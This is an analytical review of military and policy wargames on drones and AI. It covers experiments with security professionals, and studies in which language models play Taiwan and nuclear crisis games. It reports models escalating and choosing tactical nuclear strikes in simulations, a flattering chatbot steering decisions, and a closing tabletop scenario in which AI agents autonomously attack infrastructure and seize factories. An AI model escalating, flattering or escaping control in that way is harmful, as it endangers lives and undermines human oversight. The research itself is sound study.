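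They also presented each team with a single loss. Lin-Greenberg expects a state to lose patience if a rival keeps shooting down its drones, and to lose it sooner if it has few of them. In *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, from the MIT Security Studies Program, he describes incidents with drones as new rungs on the escalation ladder. A new low rung lets a government respond without killing anyone, but escalation can also start there.

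### What changes when the aircraft flies itself

The Predator in these games had a human pilot on the ground, so the results are about the absence of people on board, not about AI. Part of the logic should also apply to autonomous aircraft, because nobody on board can be killed or captured when a missile destroys one, and planners can therefore wait before responding.

This applies only when the machine is what was attacked. In Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's accident experiment, the machine killed people, and experts thought retaliation was more deserved than when human operators had made the mistake. Both events can happen within an hour in the same crisis. If an autonomous aircraft shoots down a crewed patrol plane and the other side then shoots down the autonomous aircraft, one government is reacting to the loss of a crew and the other to the loss of a machine.

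An aircraft's price and secrecy may also matter. The drone teams considered the Predator nearly disposable and its technology too old to justify a raid. One Army officer on a drone team said that for an extremely sensitive aircraft, they could send in special operations forces or bomb the wreckage. A new autonomous aircraft might be that sensitive, because its owner would badly want to keep its software from a rival. The restraint seen in the games could then disappear, even though nobody had been on board.

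Autonomy could also remove the time people use to decide against a strike. All four drone teams talked for half an hour before they decided not to strike. If the next flight's escorts have permission to return fire on their own, no planning cell will get to make that choice. Adding a self-flying aircraft as a condition in the same wargame would show whether players treat it like a Predator. A harder case to test would be one in which that aircraft had been allowed to defend itself.

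### A rival whose use of AI is known or unknown

In early 2023 the Futures Lab of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two games about a rival state that uses AI throughout its armed forces, intelligence services and foreign policy. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* calls them tabletop exercises, but unlike most tabletop exercises, they used random assignment. All 29 players had at least ten years' experience in national security.

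The players represented Green State, which has a treaty with the small Orange State. Purple State disputes Orange's waters, and both Green and Purple have nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. The players were randomly assigned to two groups in separate rooms, each with a facilitator. Both groups received the same briefing except for one intelligence estimate. One group read how extensively Purple had adopted AI, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not what role it played in Purple's decisions.

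CSIS had fixed Purple's moves beforehand without telling the players, a design that wargamers call 1.5-sided. Both groups therefore faced the same provocations, but Green's responses could not change what Purple did, so the games can't show whether a mild response would have worked better than a harsh one.

In the first round, a standoff, every player picked three responses from a menu of 24, divided equally among diplomatic, informational, military and economic measures and graded from 1 to 6 by how escalatory they were. In the second round, Purple fired about 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange State. Half got through, killing four of Green's military advisers and about 20 of Orange's personnel. Players then chose a military response and the part of Purple's "battle network" to hit: its sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making or weapons.

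In the third round, Purple attacked across the region, hitting Green's early-warning radars, intelligence satellites and bomber airfields, and threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green struck again. Players also rated how likely their own response was to lead to nuclear escalation, on a scale from 1 (no risk) through 3 (conventional strikes on nuclear forces) to 6 (a large nuclear attack on civilians).

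| Round | What CSIS compared | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mix of diplomatic, informational, military and economic measures | No |
| 1 | Strength of the measures (1–6) | No |
| 2 and 3 | Part of the battle network to attack | No |
| 2 | Perceived risk of nuclear escalation (1–6) | No |
| 3 | Perceived risk of nuclear escalation (1–6) | No |
| 3 | Strength of the conventional military response | Yes, stronger when Purple's AI was unknown |

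In the last comparison, players who knew about Purple's AI ordered limited strikes. Those who did not know ordered a more decisive but still non-nuclear attack, arguing that they had to "escalate to de-escalate". CSIS explains this as an attempt to use force to make up for missing intelligence.

The explanation makes sense, but the result is fragile. If the six comparisons were independent and each used the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce at least one significant difference about a quarter of the time. The players' choices also weren't independent, because they discussed the crisis in their rooms before choosing. With two games of two rooms each, there were at most four discussions, and one persuasive hawk could have swayed several players at once.

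The null results are no more reliable, since comparing 15 players with 14 gives a margin of error of about plus or minus 36 percentage points for a choice that half of them make. CSIS concludes that varying levels of AI had no observable effect on strategy, and that this finding runs contrary to the view of AI as inherently escalatory. Even a much larger sample could not have supported the second conclusion, because both groups faced a rival with AI. If the rival's AI had frightened both groups into harsher measures, the comparison would still have shown no difference. CSIS recommends adding a condition without AI in future games.

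CSIS also draws conclusions from the pattern of signals within the first round, although the groups did not differ significantly in overall strength. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose the weakest measures ten times, apparently because they expected a good detection system to notice a quiet signal. Players who did not know chose them four times. They preferred measures of strength 3, which they used to probe and which made up 60 percent of their choices, compared with 36 percent in the other group. (The percentages imply about 39 choices in each group, which corresponds to 26 players, not 29.) With six levels of strength to compare, a gap like this is likely to appear somewhere by chance, and this one would be borderline significant even if every choice had been independent.

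The discussions are more useful than the tests. Players who knew about Purple's AI worried that its automated warning systems would misread extra reconnaissance flights, but they sent the flights anyway and relied on diplomats to explain them. The other group made more diplomatic approaches and wanted each side to understand what the other's AI could do. Some of its members feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms with old data and its leaders with worse advice. A multiple-choice survey would have revealed this new way for an attack to backfire only if the researchers had already thought to ask about it.

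The groups also gave different reasons for their targets. Players who knew about the AI discussed confusing or disabling the systems that help Purple's leaders decide, to slow the crisis down and keep Purple from retaliating at machine speed. They were wary of hitting data centres, which often share sites with civilian power and telecommunications. Players who did not know about the AI preferred to destroy weapons because they could predict the effect. This preference matches their stronger attack in the third round, and may be the best reason to take that result seriously despite its weak statistical support.

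Even so, the cause may be missing intelligence rather than AI. A government that didn't know how many missiles Purple had might also use more force to be safe. Testing this would require a version of the game in which players lacked intelligence about an ordinary weapon.

### Election interference run by an AI

Christopher Whyte, a political scientist at the Wilder School of Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU), did include a condition without AI, and his simulations are far larger. According to the school, almost 700 professionals in emergency management and homeland security took part in one of them, in which a foreign government was interfering in an election in their country. Participants were randomly assigned to face human hackers without AI, hackers with "tactical" help from AI, or an operation run by the attackers' "strategic" AI program.

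Participants who faced human or AI-assisted hackers mostly acted as they had been trained to. Those who faced the strategic AI doubted their training, hesitated and asked for more intelligence. Whyte (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, describes this pattern as being wary of overstepping and unwilling to be assertive.

The two accounts differ on who took part. The VCU Wilder School lists participants from the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Slovenia, while the research note's abstract describes them as national security decision-makers from across the United States. The note may use only the American part of a larger sample. If so, the "almost 700" figure doesn't apply to its results, and the hesitation has been shown in fewer people and only one country. Neither account reports how much longer participants waited or how many more requests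 they made, and with hundreds of participants even a small difference can be statistically significant.

The hesitation can be reasonable, even though national security organizations train people to overcome it, because someone who understands an attacker less well gains more from another report. Suppose an official must decide whether to shut down a website that publishes election results. An unnecessary shutdown would do 40 units of damage, leaving the site up during a real attack would do 100, and waiting an hour for a report that settles the question would do 5. If she recognizes the work of human hackers and is 95 percent sure that the attack is real, the expected damage from shutting down at once is 2, so she should do it. If an AI produced the signs of an attack and she is only 70 percent sure, the expected damage from shutting down at once is 12, so she should wait for the report.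 She chooses the option with the lower expected damage in both cases, though an observer would see hesitation in the second.

Participants may also have taken the label "strategic" to mean more than the absence of people. An operation that a single AI or general directs from start to finish sounds more capable than one run by a collection of hackers. To isolate the effect of AI, the experiment would need a fourth group facing an equally coordinated campaign under human command.

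### The professionals who expected AI to replace them

A small group of participants, who believed that AI could eventually take over their profession entirely, reacted differently. According to the VCU Wilder School, they responded to the strategic AI recklessly, accepting risks and going against their training. Whyte calls their outlook the "Great Machine" problem, after the discredited theory that great men make history. His example of an earlier great machine is radio, which inspired attempts to build death rays before engineers used it for radar.

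The abstract supports a milder claim, that AI's restraining effect disappears for these people and that education does less to steer them towards prudent choices. Someone who loses that restraint behaves like a colleague who faces human hackers, and would have to take more risks than that colleague to count as reckless. Whyte may have found recklessness too, but only a comparison of the same group across all three scenarios could show it. Without that comparison, people who take risks against every kind of attacker would look like people whom AI makes rash.

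The experiment also didn't randomly assign belief in replacement, so it can't show what that belief causes. People who hold it may be younger, less attached to their jobs, or more drawn to dramatic ideas. The group was also small. If it made up 8 percent of 700 participants, only about 19 believers would have faced the strategic AI, and a few unusual people could account for the result. To test the belief's effect, researchers could randomly give professionals either an article predicting the end of their occupation or one about AI as an assistant, then run the simulation.

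The VCU Wilder School and the abstract also disagree about training. The school writes that experience and education moderated reactions to the AI-assisted hackers but had no effect against the strategic AI. According to the abstract, training did shape reactions to AI, and education lost most of its influence among those who expect to be replaced. If the school is right, existing training prepares no one for an attack by a strategic AI, whereas the abstract implies that it helps most people and that an employer could use a questionnaire to identify the minority it doesn't help.

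### One's own AI in command

Whyte's *Bolts from the blue* (*International Relations*) reports two large simulations with military and policy professionals. The VCU Wilder School describes three conditions: no AI, AI as a decision aid, and AI with authority to decide by itself. Participants behaved much as in an ordinary crisis when AI was an aid, but they hesitated, reported more uncertainty and again asked for more intelligence when it was in charge.

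Here the AI appears to belong to the participants' own side, because the summary introduces it as an unfamiliar system suddenly available to the officials. An official who hesitates against an attacker's AI gives the attacker time and may lose an opportunity. If his own government's AI has authority to act, however, hesitating may let its decision stand, so he may lose control without giving any order. A request for more intelligence could then be an attempt to check the AI, which would help only if the answer arrives before the AI acts.

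The article attributes the behaviour to uncertainty about what the system can do, who is in command, and who bears moral responsibility. It concludes that exposing leaders to new technology will not solve the problem by itself. This seems right for responsibility, since using a system every day does not settle who answers for its mistakes. Familiarity should help more with uncertainty about capability. But the aircraft task gives some reason for concern about the effects of familiarity, because people with a little background in AI followed the AI's advice more than people with none.

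The two publications both use three conditions, ranging from no AI to AI in charge, and both recruit security professionals. Both find hesitation and requests for intelligence only when AI is in charge. They may report separate experiments, or some of the participants may be the same. Until that is clear, it is safer to count them as one body of evidence than as a finding and its replication.

*Learning to trust Skynet* (Whyte, 2023) reports two experiments on AI in decisions about cyber conflict. Technical expertise helped people judge how useful and credible information was, but it helped less when they perceived a human in the loop. They were also willing to act on less information in that case. Whyte finds this worrying because effective human oversight is hard to build. An official may be less careful after seeing that a person has approved the machine's output, even if that person had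 only thirty seconds and no way to check it.

### Bolder or more cautious

| Study | Feature that varied | Reaction of experienced people |
|---|---|---|
| Lin-Greenberg | Loss of a drone or a crewed aircraft | Milder retaliation for the drone |
| CSIS | Rival's AI known or unknown | No clear difference at first, stronger conventional attack in round 3 when unknown |
| Whyte, election interference | Attack by humans, by AI-assisted humans or by AI | Hesitation against the AI, except among those who expect AI to replace them |
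| Whyte, *Bolts from the blue* | No AI, AI as an aid or AI in charge | Hesitation when AI is in charge |

On this evidence, AI makes most experienced people more cautious when it takes over decisions and changes little when it assists a human. Almost all of the support comes from Whyte, because Lin-Greenberg's teams had no AI in their scenario and CSIS had no comparison group without AI.

Caution also took different forms in these studies. The drone teams chose protests over missiles within half an hour, while Whyte's participants were slow to decide. An official who waits for the last report may still order a massive strike. A game that recorded how long each team took, how many requests it made and how severe its final order was would show whether delay leads to restraint or only postpones a severe response.

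The only sign of boldness across a whole group came in the third round of the CSIS game, after Purple had struck Green's own forces. In the first round, the same players had responded to their uncertainty about Purple's AI with diplomacy and reconnaissance. Uncertainty may make people careful when waiting carries little risk, and aggressive when they believe the next attack could disarm them. Whyte's scenario concerned an election rather than a missile attack, so his participants could safely ask for another report. If this pattern holds, an experiment that stops before the fighting starts will make AI seem to have a calming effect.

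People seem to slow down when they can't identify a human behind a rival's decisions. Whyte's professionals behaved normally as long as the hackers were people with better tools. At CSIS, the players who knew about Purple's AI spent much of the first round working out how to get a clear message to its human leaders. In the 2023 experiments, merely perceiving a person in the loop made decision-makers willing to act on less information. A rival that wanted to delay an American response might therefore exaggerate how much of its campaign a machine controls, much as Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could benefit from the suspicion that it has automated its nuclear forces. If the CSIS result is real, the same bluff would be dangerous once fighting had started, because officials who can't tell how a rival's machines work may strike harder.

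## Expert players compared with language models

In *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues at Stanford University compared language models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams, using the same wargame, briefing and list of orders for both. (The abstract in the conference proceedings still gives 107 experts, the number in earlier versions.) The experts had backgrounds in universities, intelligence, the armed forces or government, and the sample leaned towards an American perspective.

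### The Taiwan Strait crisis

The game takes place in 2026. The United States has promised Taiwan advanced missiles that will need up to 1,000 American advisers on the island, and China has responded with exercises that look like a rehearsal for an invasion. A US carrier group sails towards the Taiwan Strait, where Chinese maritime militia boats crowd its ships. When a helicopter carries security personnel to a destroyer with a mechanical fault, the militia fires on it with light weapons. Nobody is hurt, and the American commander holds fire.

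Each team played senior officials advising the president, who told them to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalation, in that order of priority. The commander had asked permission to use a new AI system that coordinates the ships' defences. It could choose targets and leave the firing to a person, or do both itself, which would make the defences 25 to 30 percent more effective.

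In the first move, teams recommended rules for opening fire and for using the system. The researchers randomly varied how often the system had assessed threats correctly in tests (70–85 percent or 95–99 percent of the time) and how much training its crew had (basic or extensive).

Every team began the second move with the same accident. The president had authorized the system, regardless of the team's recommendation, and it had fired on militia boats and killed Chinese fishermen. Teams then chose from a list of responses ranging from diplomacy and sanctions to cyber operations and invasion. This time the researchers varied China's posture. In one version China called for calm and the militia withdrew, while in the other China claimed the seas around Taiwan as internal waters and moved to control the island's airspace.

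### What the expert teams chose

China's posture had a statistically significant effect on the teams' choices, but the AI system's accuracy and the crew's training did not. The result for accuracy is surprising because a system at the bottom of the lower accuracy range misjudges three threats in ten, and the officers in Lushenko's survey said they trusted precise systems more. It would be worrying if experts stated this preference in a questionnaire but ignored accuracy when writing orders.

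The wargame can't rule out that the system's accuracy affected the teams' orders. If half of the 48 teams had the more accurate system, the game compared two groups of 24. For an order that half the teams choose, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 28 percentage points either way. Accuracy could therefore have changed the orders of one team in five without producing a statistically significant result.

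Teams were fairly consistent from one move to the next. Those that acted aggressively in the first move did so again in the second 94 percent of the time, while teams that began with restraint turned aggressive 65 percent of the time. The version of China each team faced was assigned at random, and all teams faced the same accident, so the gap probably reflects differences among the players. A president might therefore have received quite different advice from a different set of deputies.

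But Lamparth and colleagues used "aggressive" broadly, so the 94 percent doesn't mean that nearly all these teams wanted to attack China. The researchers coded 12 of the 14 entries on the second list as aggressive, including "defend", "preserve status quo/deter" and the collection of foreign intelligence. Only diplomacy and economic incentives counted as de-escalation. In the first move, even leaving both targeting and firing to humans counted as aggressive.

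Every team also had the AI system and saw it misfire. There was no version in which a human gunner killed the fishermen by mistake, so the results can't show whether the experts responded differently because a machine was at fault. Adding that version would complement Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's accident experiment, in which the machine belonged to the other side.

### How the simulated teams differed

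The researchers then gave the game to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. In each game, a single model simulated a whole team. It received the players' ages, professions and other details. For each move, it wrote a conversation of about 1,050 words among six officials and stated the team's decision. Each model played 80 games in the final set-up.

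| Players | Actions (of 21) chosen about as often as the experts chose them | Aggressive in move 2 after an aggressive move 1 | Aggressive in move 2 after a restrained move 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100% | 86% |

The first column of numbers uses a lenient standard, because it counts an action as matching whenever the difference was not statistically significant. With 48 human games and 80 simulated ones, a gap of up to about 18 percentage points on a common action would count as a match. The oldest model matched the experts on the most actions, so the more capable models did not imitate them more closely.

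All three models chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than the experts to let the AI system pick targets, provided that a human did the firing. In the second move, all three models favoured increasing domestic defence production. GPT-3.5 was 23 points more likely than either of the other models to fire on Chinese vessels near the carrier group, and more than 50 points more likely to call up civilian reserves. GPT-4o tended to choose special operations.

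Whether the models were more aggressive than people depended on how the researchers prompted them. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave a team's decision without first writing a conversation, their choices were less aggressive than the experts'. Writing the conversation first brought them closer to the experts' level of aggression, but they then ordered more actions in total than the experts did. GPT-4o became more aggressive than the experts as the conversation grew longer. The same model could therefore give an official different advice depending on whether the official asked for a recommendation or a simulated debate.

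Including the president's three priorities in the briefing also made restraint less likely, even though one of them was avoiding escalation. GPT-3.5 chose to fire on Chinese vessels 17 points more often when the briefing included the priorities than when it left them out. GPT-4 did not fire more often, but it chose two of the hold-fire orders less often, by 24 points each. The models may have given most weight to the first priority, protecting American lives.

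In the simulated discussions, almost every character spoke once, stated a preference and agreed with the others, which the paper calls a "farcical harmony". Telling the models that the players had to argue their way to agreement did not improve the discussions, although GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote better ones than GPT-3.5. Lin-Greenberg's human players, by contrast, argued over whether to strike and what to target.

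Changing the players' backgrounds made no significant difference to any model's choices, even when everyone on a team was described as a strict pacifist or everyone as an aggressive sociopath. Among the human teams, early restraint or aggression carried over into the second move. The models reproduced some of that consistency, regardless of the backgrounds the players were given.

### Two games at George Mason University

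*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a game that George Mason University adapted from the Stanford scenario and ran once, in December 2023. Nine people, including a former ambassador and a former Pentagon official for East Asia, played a committee of the National Security Council. GPT-4 played a second committee with the same nine posts. Staff members played China and answered each committee separately over three turns.

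The human committee was much more forceful than GPT-4. It authorized lethal force if needed to reach a stranded destroyer, prepared to escort merchant ships through a Chinese blockade, ordered a cyber operation against Chinese jamming, and threatened to cut a major Chinese bank off from international payments. GPT-4 tended to choose talks, defensive measures and narrow sanctions. In the last turn, China backed down against the humans, but against GPT-4 it seized Kinmen and Matsu, two groups of small islands held by Taiwan, and continued the blockade to prepare for an invasion.

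One game can't show that firmness deters or that a cautious AI adviser invites attack. This game also had a serious flaw, which Jaffer and Jones acknowledge. The China team could hear some of the human committee's discussions, so it had better evidence of the humans' resolve than any real adversary would. The China players were also Americans, who may have assumed that Chinese leaders reason as they do. The human committee had decided not to use force to defend the two island groups, while GPT-4 had recommended preparing a rapid response there, so the result did not follow the actual plans.

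The way the George Mason staff questioned GPT-4 helps reconcile its caution with the Stanford results. They asked it for recommendations rather than a long debate, and doing so also made GPT-4 milder than the experts in the Stanford experiment.

The debriefing is more useful than the outcome for judging AI as an adviser. GPT-4 had proposed evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a campaign to counter Chinese propaganda, none of which the human players had considered. They said they would probably have considered such ideas, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI assistant had raised them. But their answer was hypothetical, and they gave it when nothing was at stake. GPT-4 was also an unreliable assistant. It ranked the goals of only four of its nine officials in the first turn and none in the second. The staff chose not to ask again, though a real official surely would have.

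In November 2025 the university ran another single game, this time with the AI as the adversary. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries faced Russia, played by a standard version of ChatGPT, which the report calls 4.0. In the game, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, under naval escort. When Norway tried to board it, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. The allies then disagreed over whether to keep pressing or hold back and avoid a public defeat.

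Specialists on Russia found the AI's mix of legal claims and deniable pressure realistic but thought it too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or did anything out of proportion. This was partly because its instructions told it to subtract points for the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Wolfe considers the AI's effect on the allies a success, but without a human-run Russia for comparison, the game can't show whether the AI divided them more or less than a person would have.

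The AI also made factual mistakes. It cited a 1974 convention on safety at sea to justify a "scientific safety zone", but the convention does not provide for such zones. It also offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export there. The Latvian attaché caught the first error during play. A committee without someone who knew the convention might have spent its half hour debating a legal right that did not exist.

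### What advice a model might give

In many more studies, models play only against each other. These studies don't directly measure human judgment, but they are relevant to the advice an official would get from a model in a crisis.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models that are now old, having each one run eight countries at once. Across ten simulations of each of three scenarios, every model escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the course of the game.

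More recent models escalated further in a harsher game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers for 21 games. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides when it played a copy of itself. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 12 of its appearances, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in nine. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the game's random accidents escalated a lesser nuclear order. In about 650 choices, no model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side.

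Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in open-ended games and in all eight of its appearances in games with a time limit. Real crises often come with deadlines, so a model that an official had found restrained for months might recommend something drastic when time was short. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could have caused the change. GPT-5.2 also described one of its nuclear campaigns as "strictly limited to military targets", which a tired official could read as the moderate option.

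Nobody yet knows why models escalate in such games. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put models in charge of two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. The models found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after the researchers gave one country, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear only when they gave Red an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

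League and Dawson suggest that a game's goals, rather than the models' character, may cause the escalation. In War on the Rocks, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had blamed the models' training text, which is full of deterrence theory and has relatively little on backing down. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game also differed from Payne's in that the models wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. They say they can't tell which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only whether the game sets the goal and whether it supplies a list of moves.

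What a government should do depends on whether the training text or the objective is to blame. If it is the training text, officials need a different model or must discount this one's recommendations. If it is the objective, the person who wrote the request is largely responsible. An aide who asks how to end a dispute on American terms may get a far more dangerous plan than one who asks for the available options, and the official who reads the plan may never see what the aide asked.

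Two other studies suggest that advice depends on both the model and the set-up. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple interventions changed how far a model escalated. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) asked older models whether various countries should use force. When the only alternative was restraint, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. Two allies consulting different models, or two rivals consulting the same one, could therefore receive systematically different advice about similar crises.

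More restrained advice is not always better. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* points out that some escalation is desirable in a real conflict, and a government that wants to deter an attack may have to risk escalation. An official needs to know whether a model tends toward escalation or restraint, and how strongly, to correct for it.

### Experts who consult a model during a crisis

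These comparisons do not show what officials would do with a language model's advice. No published crisis experiment appears to have let human players consult a model and measured how their decisions changed. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), a model advises the president in a crisis almost identical to the Stanford one. But the president is fictional, and the next prompt says it is unclear whether the president accepted the model's recommendations.

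The closest designs come from outside security policy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gave each participant ten decision tasks. Before the final decision in each task, it randomly assigned the participant to talk to an ordinary chatbot, one with a stronger tendency to flatter and agree, or none. The conversations lasted two and a half to four minutes. Participants could earn a bonus for staying engaged, an incentive to hear the chatbot out that a busy official would lack.

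In a crisis, a chatbot's flattery could make a president who already favours a strike more certain without providing any new information. Something similar may have happened in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), in which members of the public discussed government spending, including defence, with chatbots that were neutral or argued for more or less spending. Conservatives whose chatbot argued for more spending seemed to become firmer in the view they already held. Eight of the 60 conservative men argued angrily with their chatbot, mostly when it was neutral or promoted cuts. Moderates and liberals appeared easier to influence. These are the researchers' impressions of conversations about a budget, and are weak evidence of how trained officials would treat advice on a blockade.

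Jaffer and Jones suggest a future game between two human committees, only one of which has an AI assistant. Played once, it would have the same weakness as their first game. A stronger version would have several dozen teams each write a provisional recommendation, read advice and then decide. Teams would be randomly assigned advice favouring force or restraint, and randomly led to believe that it came from a model or a human analyst. Comparing how often teams changed their recommendations would show how far the advice moved them and how much of that effect was due to its supposed source.

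Over-reliance would still be hard to identify without a correct answer, but researchers could build a test from the kind of mistake that the Latvian attaché caught. They could plant a false but checkable claim in the advice, such as a right that a treaty does not grant, and put the treaty in the briefing folder. Teams that built their plan on the claim without checking it would be showing automation bias, regardless of the plan's merits.

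### Whether models can replace scarce experts

Stanford needed 214 experts to obtain 48 games, while a model can play hundreds in an afternoon. Models are therefore an attractive substitute for officials whom researchers can't recruit. Human players also vary from day to day, and no experiment can control for everything in their backgrounds. League and Dawson argue that researchers can specify what a simulated player knows, repeat the game exactly and record far more of its course. In *Human vs. Machine*, GPT-4 and GPT-4o also reproduced the experts' pattern on all three randomized features: China's posture had an effect, but accuracy and training did not.

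That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two of the three are null results, which a model that ignored the description of the AI system would also produce. The third requires only that players react when China claims control of the airspace around Taiwan.

Newer models have not clearly closed the gap. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with groups of American graduate students in four simulations, three of them geopolitical and one about a wildfire. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 percent of the time. In the second round, which the wildfire simulation did not have, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent. Each choice had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students about 17 to 33 percent of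 the time. The comparison may understate how well the models did, because it doesn't show how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other. Because the players were students rather than officials, even a perfect match would not have shown that the models could replace an elite sample.

If a language model misjudges how people behave, running it more times won't correct the error. Suppose that 30 percent of expert teams would open fire in some crisis, but a model does so in half its games. A thousand runs of the model would give an estimate of 50 percent, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Forty-eight human teams would give an estimate of about 30 percent with a margin of 13 points, which is less precise but much closer to the truth. League and Dawson compare repeated runs of one model to weighing a steak again and again with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

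The models' insensitivity to players' backgrounds is an even greater obstacle in experiments on crises involving AI. Researchers recruit elites because they suspect that experience, rank or training changes how people judge AI. A model that makes the same choices for a team of pacifists as for a team of sociopaths can't be used to test that suspicion. Newer models may well follow character descriptions better, but a convincing portrayal of a hawkish general wouldn't show that a model can predict what such generals do.

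Models may also recite what they have read instead of reasoning. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the war. A model that has read about a published experiment could likewise repeat its result, and would then look like an accurate substitute for human participants only when researchers tested it on old studies.

Panda and Reddie conclude in War on the Rocks that models playing wargames produce data about models, not about the human behaviour that drives conflict. League and Dawson agree, but argue that people and AI may make future decisions together, so the AI is also worth studying. Their argument supports adding models to wargames as advisers to human players, but not as replacements for them.

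Using models to prepare studies with experts is easier to defend than using them to replace the experts. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) treats experiments with models as a way to generate hypotheses, and holds that they can't replace human-subject experiments or expert surveys. Researchers could first run a new crisis on several models to find confusing instructions, options that nobody chooses and features that seem to matter, then give the experts the revised version. They could also publish the models' predictions before the experts play. A record of correct predictions about real officials, in crises absent from the models' training data, would be a good reason to use models for more of the work.

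## Policy exercises without a comparison group

Researchers consider replacing officials with language models partly because officials are hard to recruit. Policy exercises often recruit officials, but usually for a discussion of a few hours and without the random assignment that some wargames use.

### The "Day After" format

Several recent exercises on AI use a format that RAND, an American research organization, developed in the early 1990s to study the spread of nuclear weapons. Players act as a cabinet or as the president's senior advisers. They hear a briefing on a crisis, discuss it and recommend a response, then repeat this after the crisis has changed, usually for the worse. Finally, they return to the present and discuss which policies would have prevented the crisis or limited the damage, a step sometimes called backcasting. An official who couldn't find out during the exercise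 which power stations were vulnerable may then see more reason to order a survey of them.

*"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes the original project as "fundamentally exploratory". More than 200 people from government agencies, Congress, the armed services, the press and Washington research organizations played through four series of scenarios in which someone had used nuclear weapons. RAND didn't need a comparison group because it wanted to learn how Washington's policy community was thinking and which options it was likely to debate.

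RAND now runs many policy exercises about AI. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions by October 2025, which used nine scenarios about artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. One of the *Infinite Potential* reports (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions in which 119 people faced a simulated pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

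### A state-backed model in criminal hands

The exercises with the most senior players took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports one session in each country, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

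In the first turn, criminals use a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. In the second turn, a competitor offers an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so the government can no longer contain the problem by pressuring one company.

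The officials debated whether they faced a national crisis or a routine operational problem, which took time they could have spent responding. They later wanted governments to agree in advance on thresholds for a national crisis. The decision was harder because acting against FlowGPT's developer meant admitting a failure and damaging a company that the state regarded as a strategic asset. The government had no reliable way to test the model, so it had to trust the developer's assessment. The officials therefore wanted independent experts who could evaluate AI. They also wanted developers to share more information, which governments could demand in return for public money and contracts.

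Their other priorities were more conventional. They wanted reviews of how exposed critical infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, and found specific advice for the organizations most at risk more useful than broad warnings. They also wanted international arrangements that could take effect quickly, since negotiations during the crisis were too slow. They discussed whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with trusted allies or more broadly, possibly even with adversaries.

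RAND's summary combines the results of the three sessions and doesn't report how the countries differed. Each country had only one session, so a difference between them might as easily reflect one persuasive player as national policy.

### An attack of unknown origin

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercise sessions, held over two months starting in spring 2025, about a cyberattack that the US government can't trace. The 50 participants played the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. In the first turn, an attacker has struck autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through systems worldwide and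 begun taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

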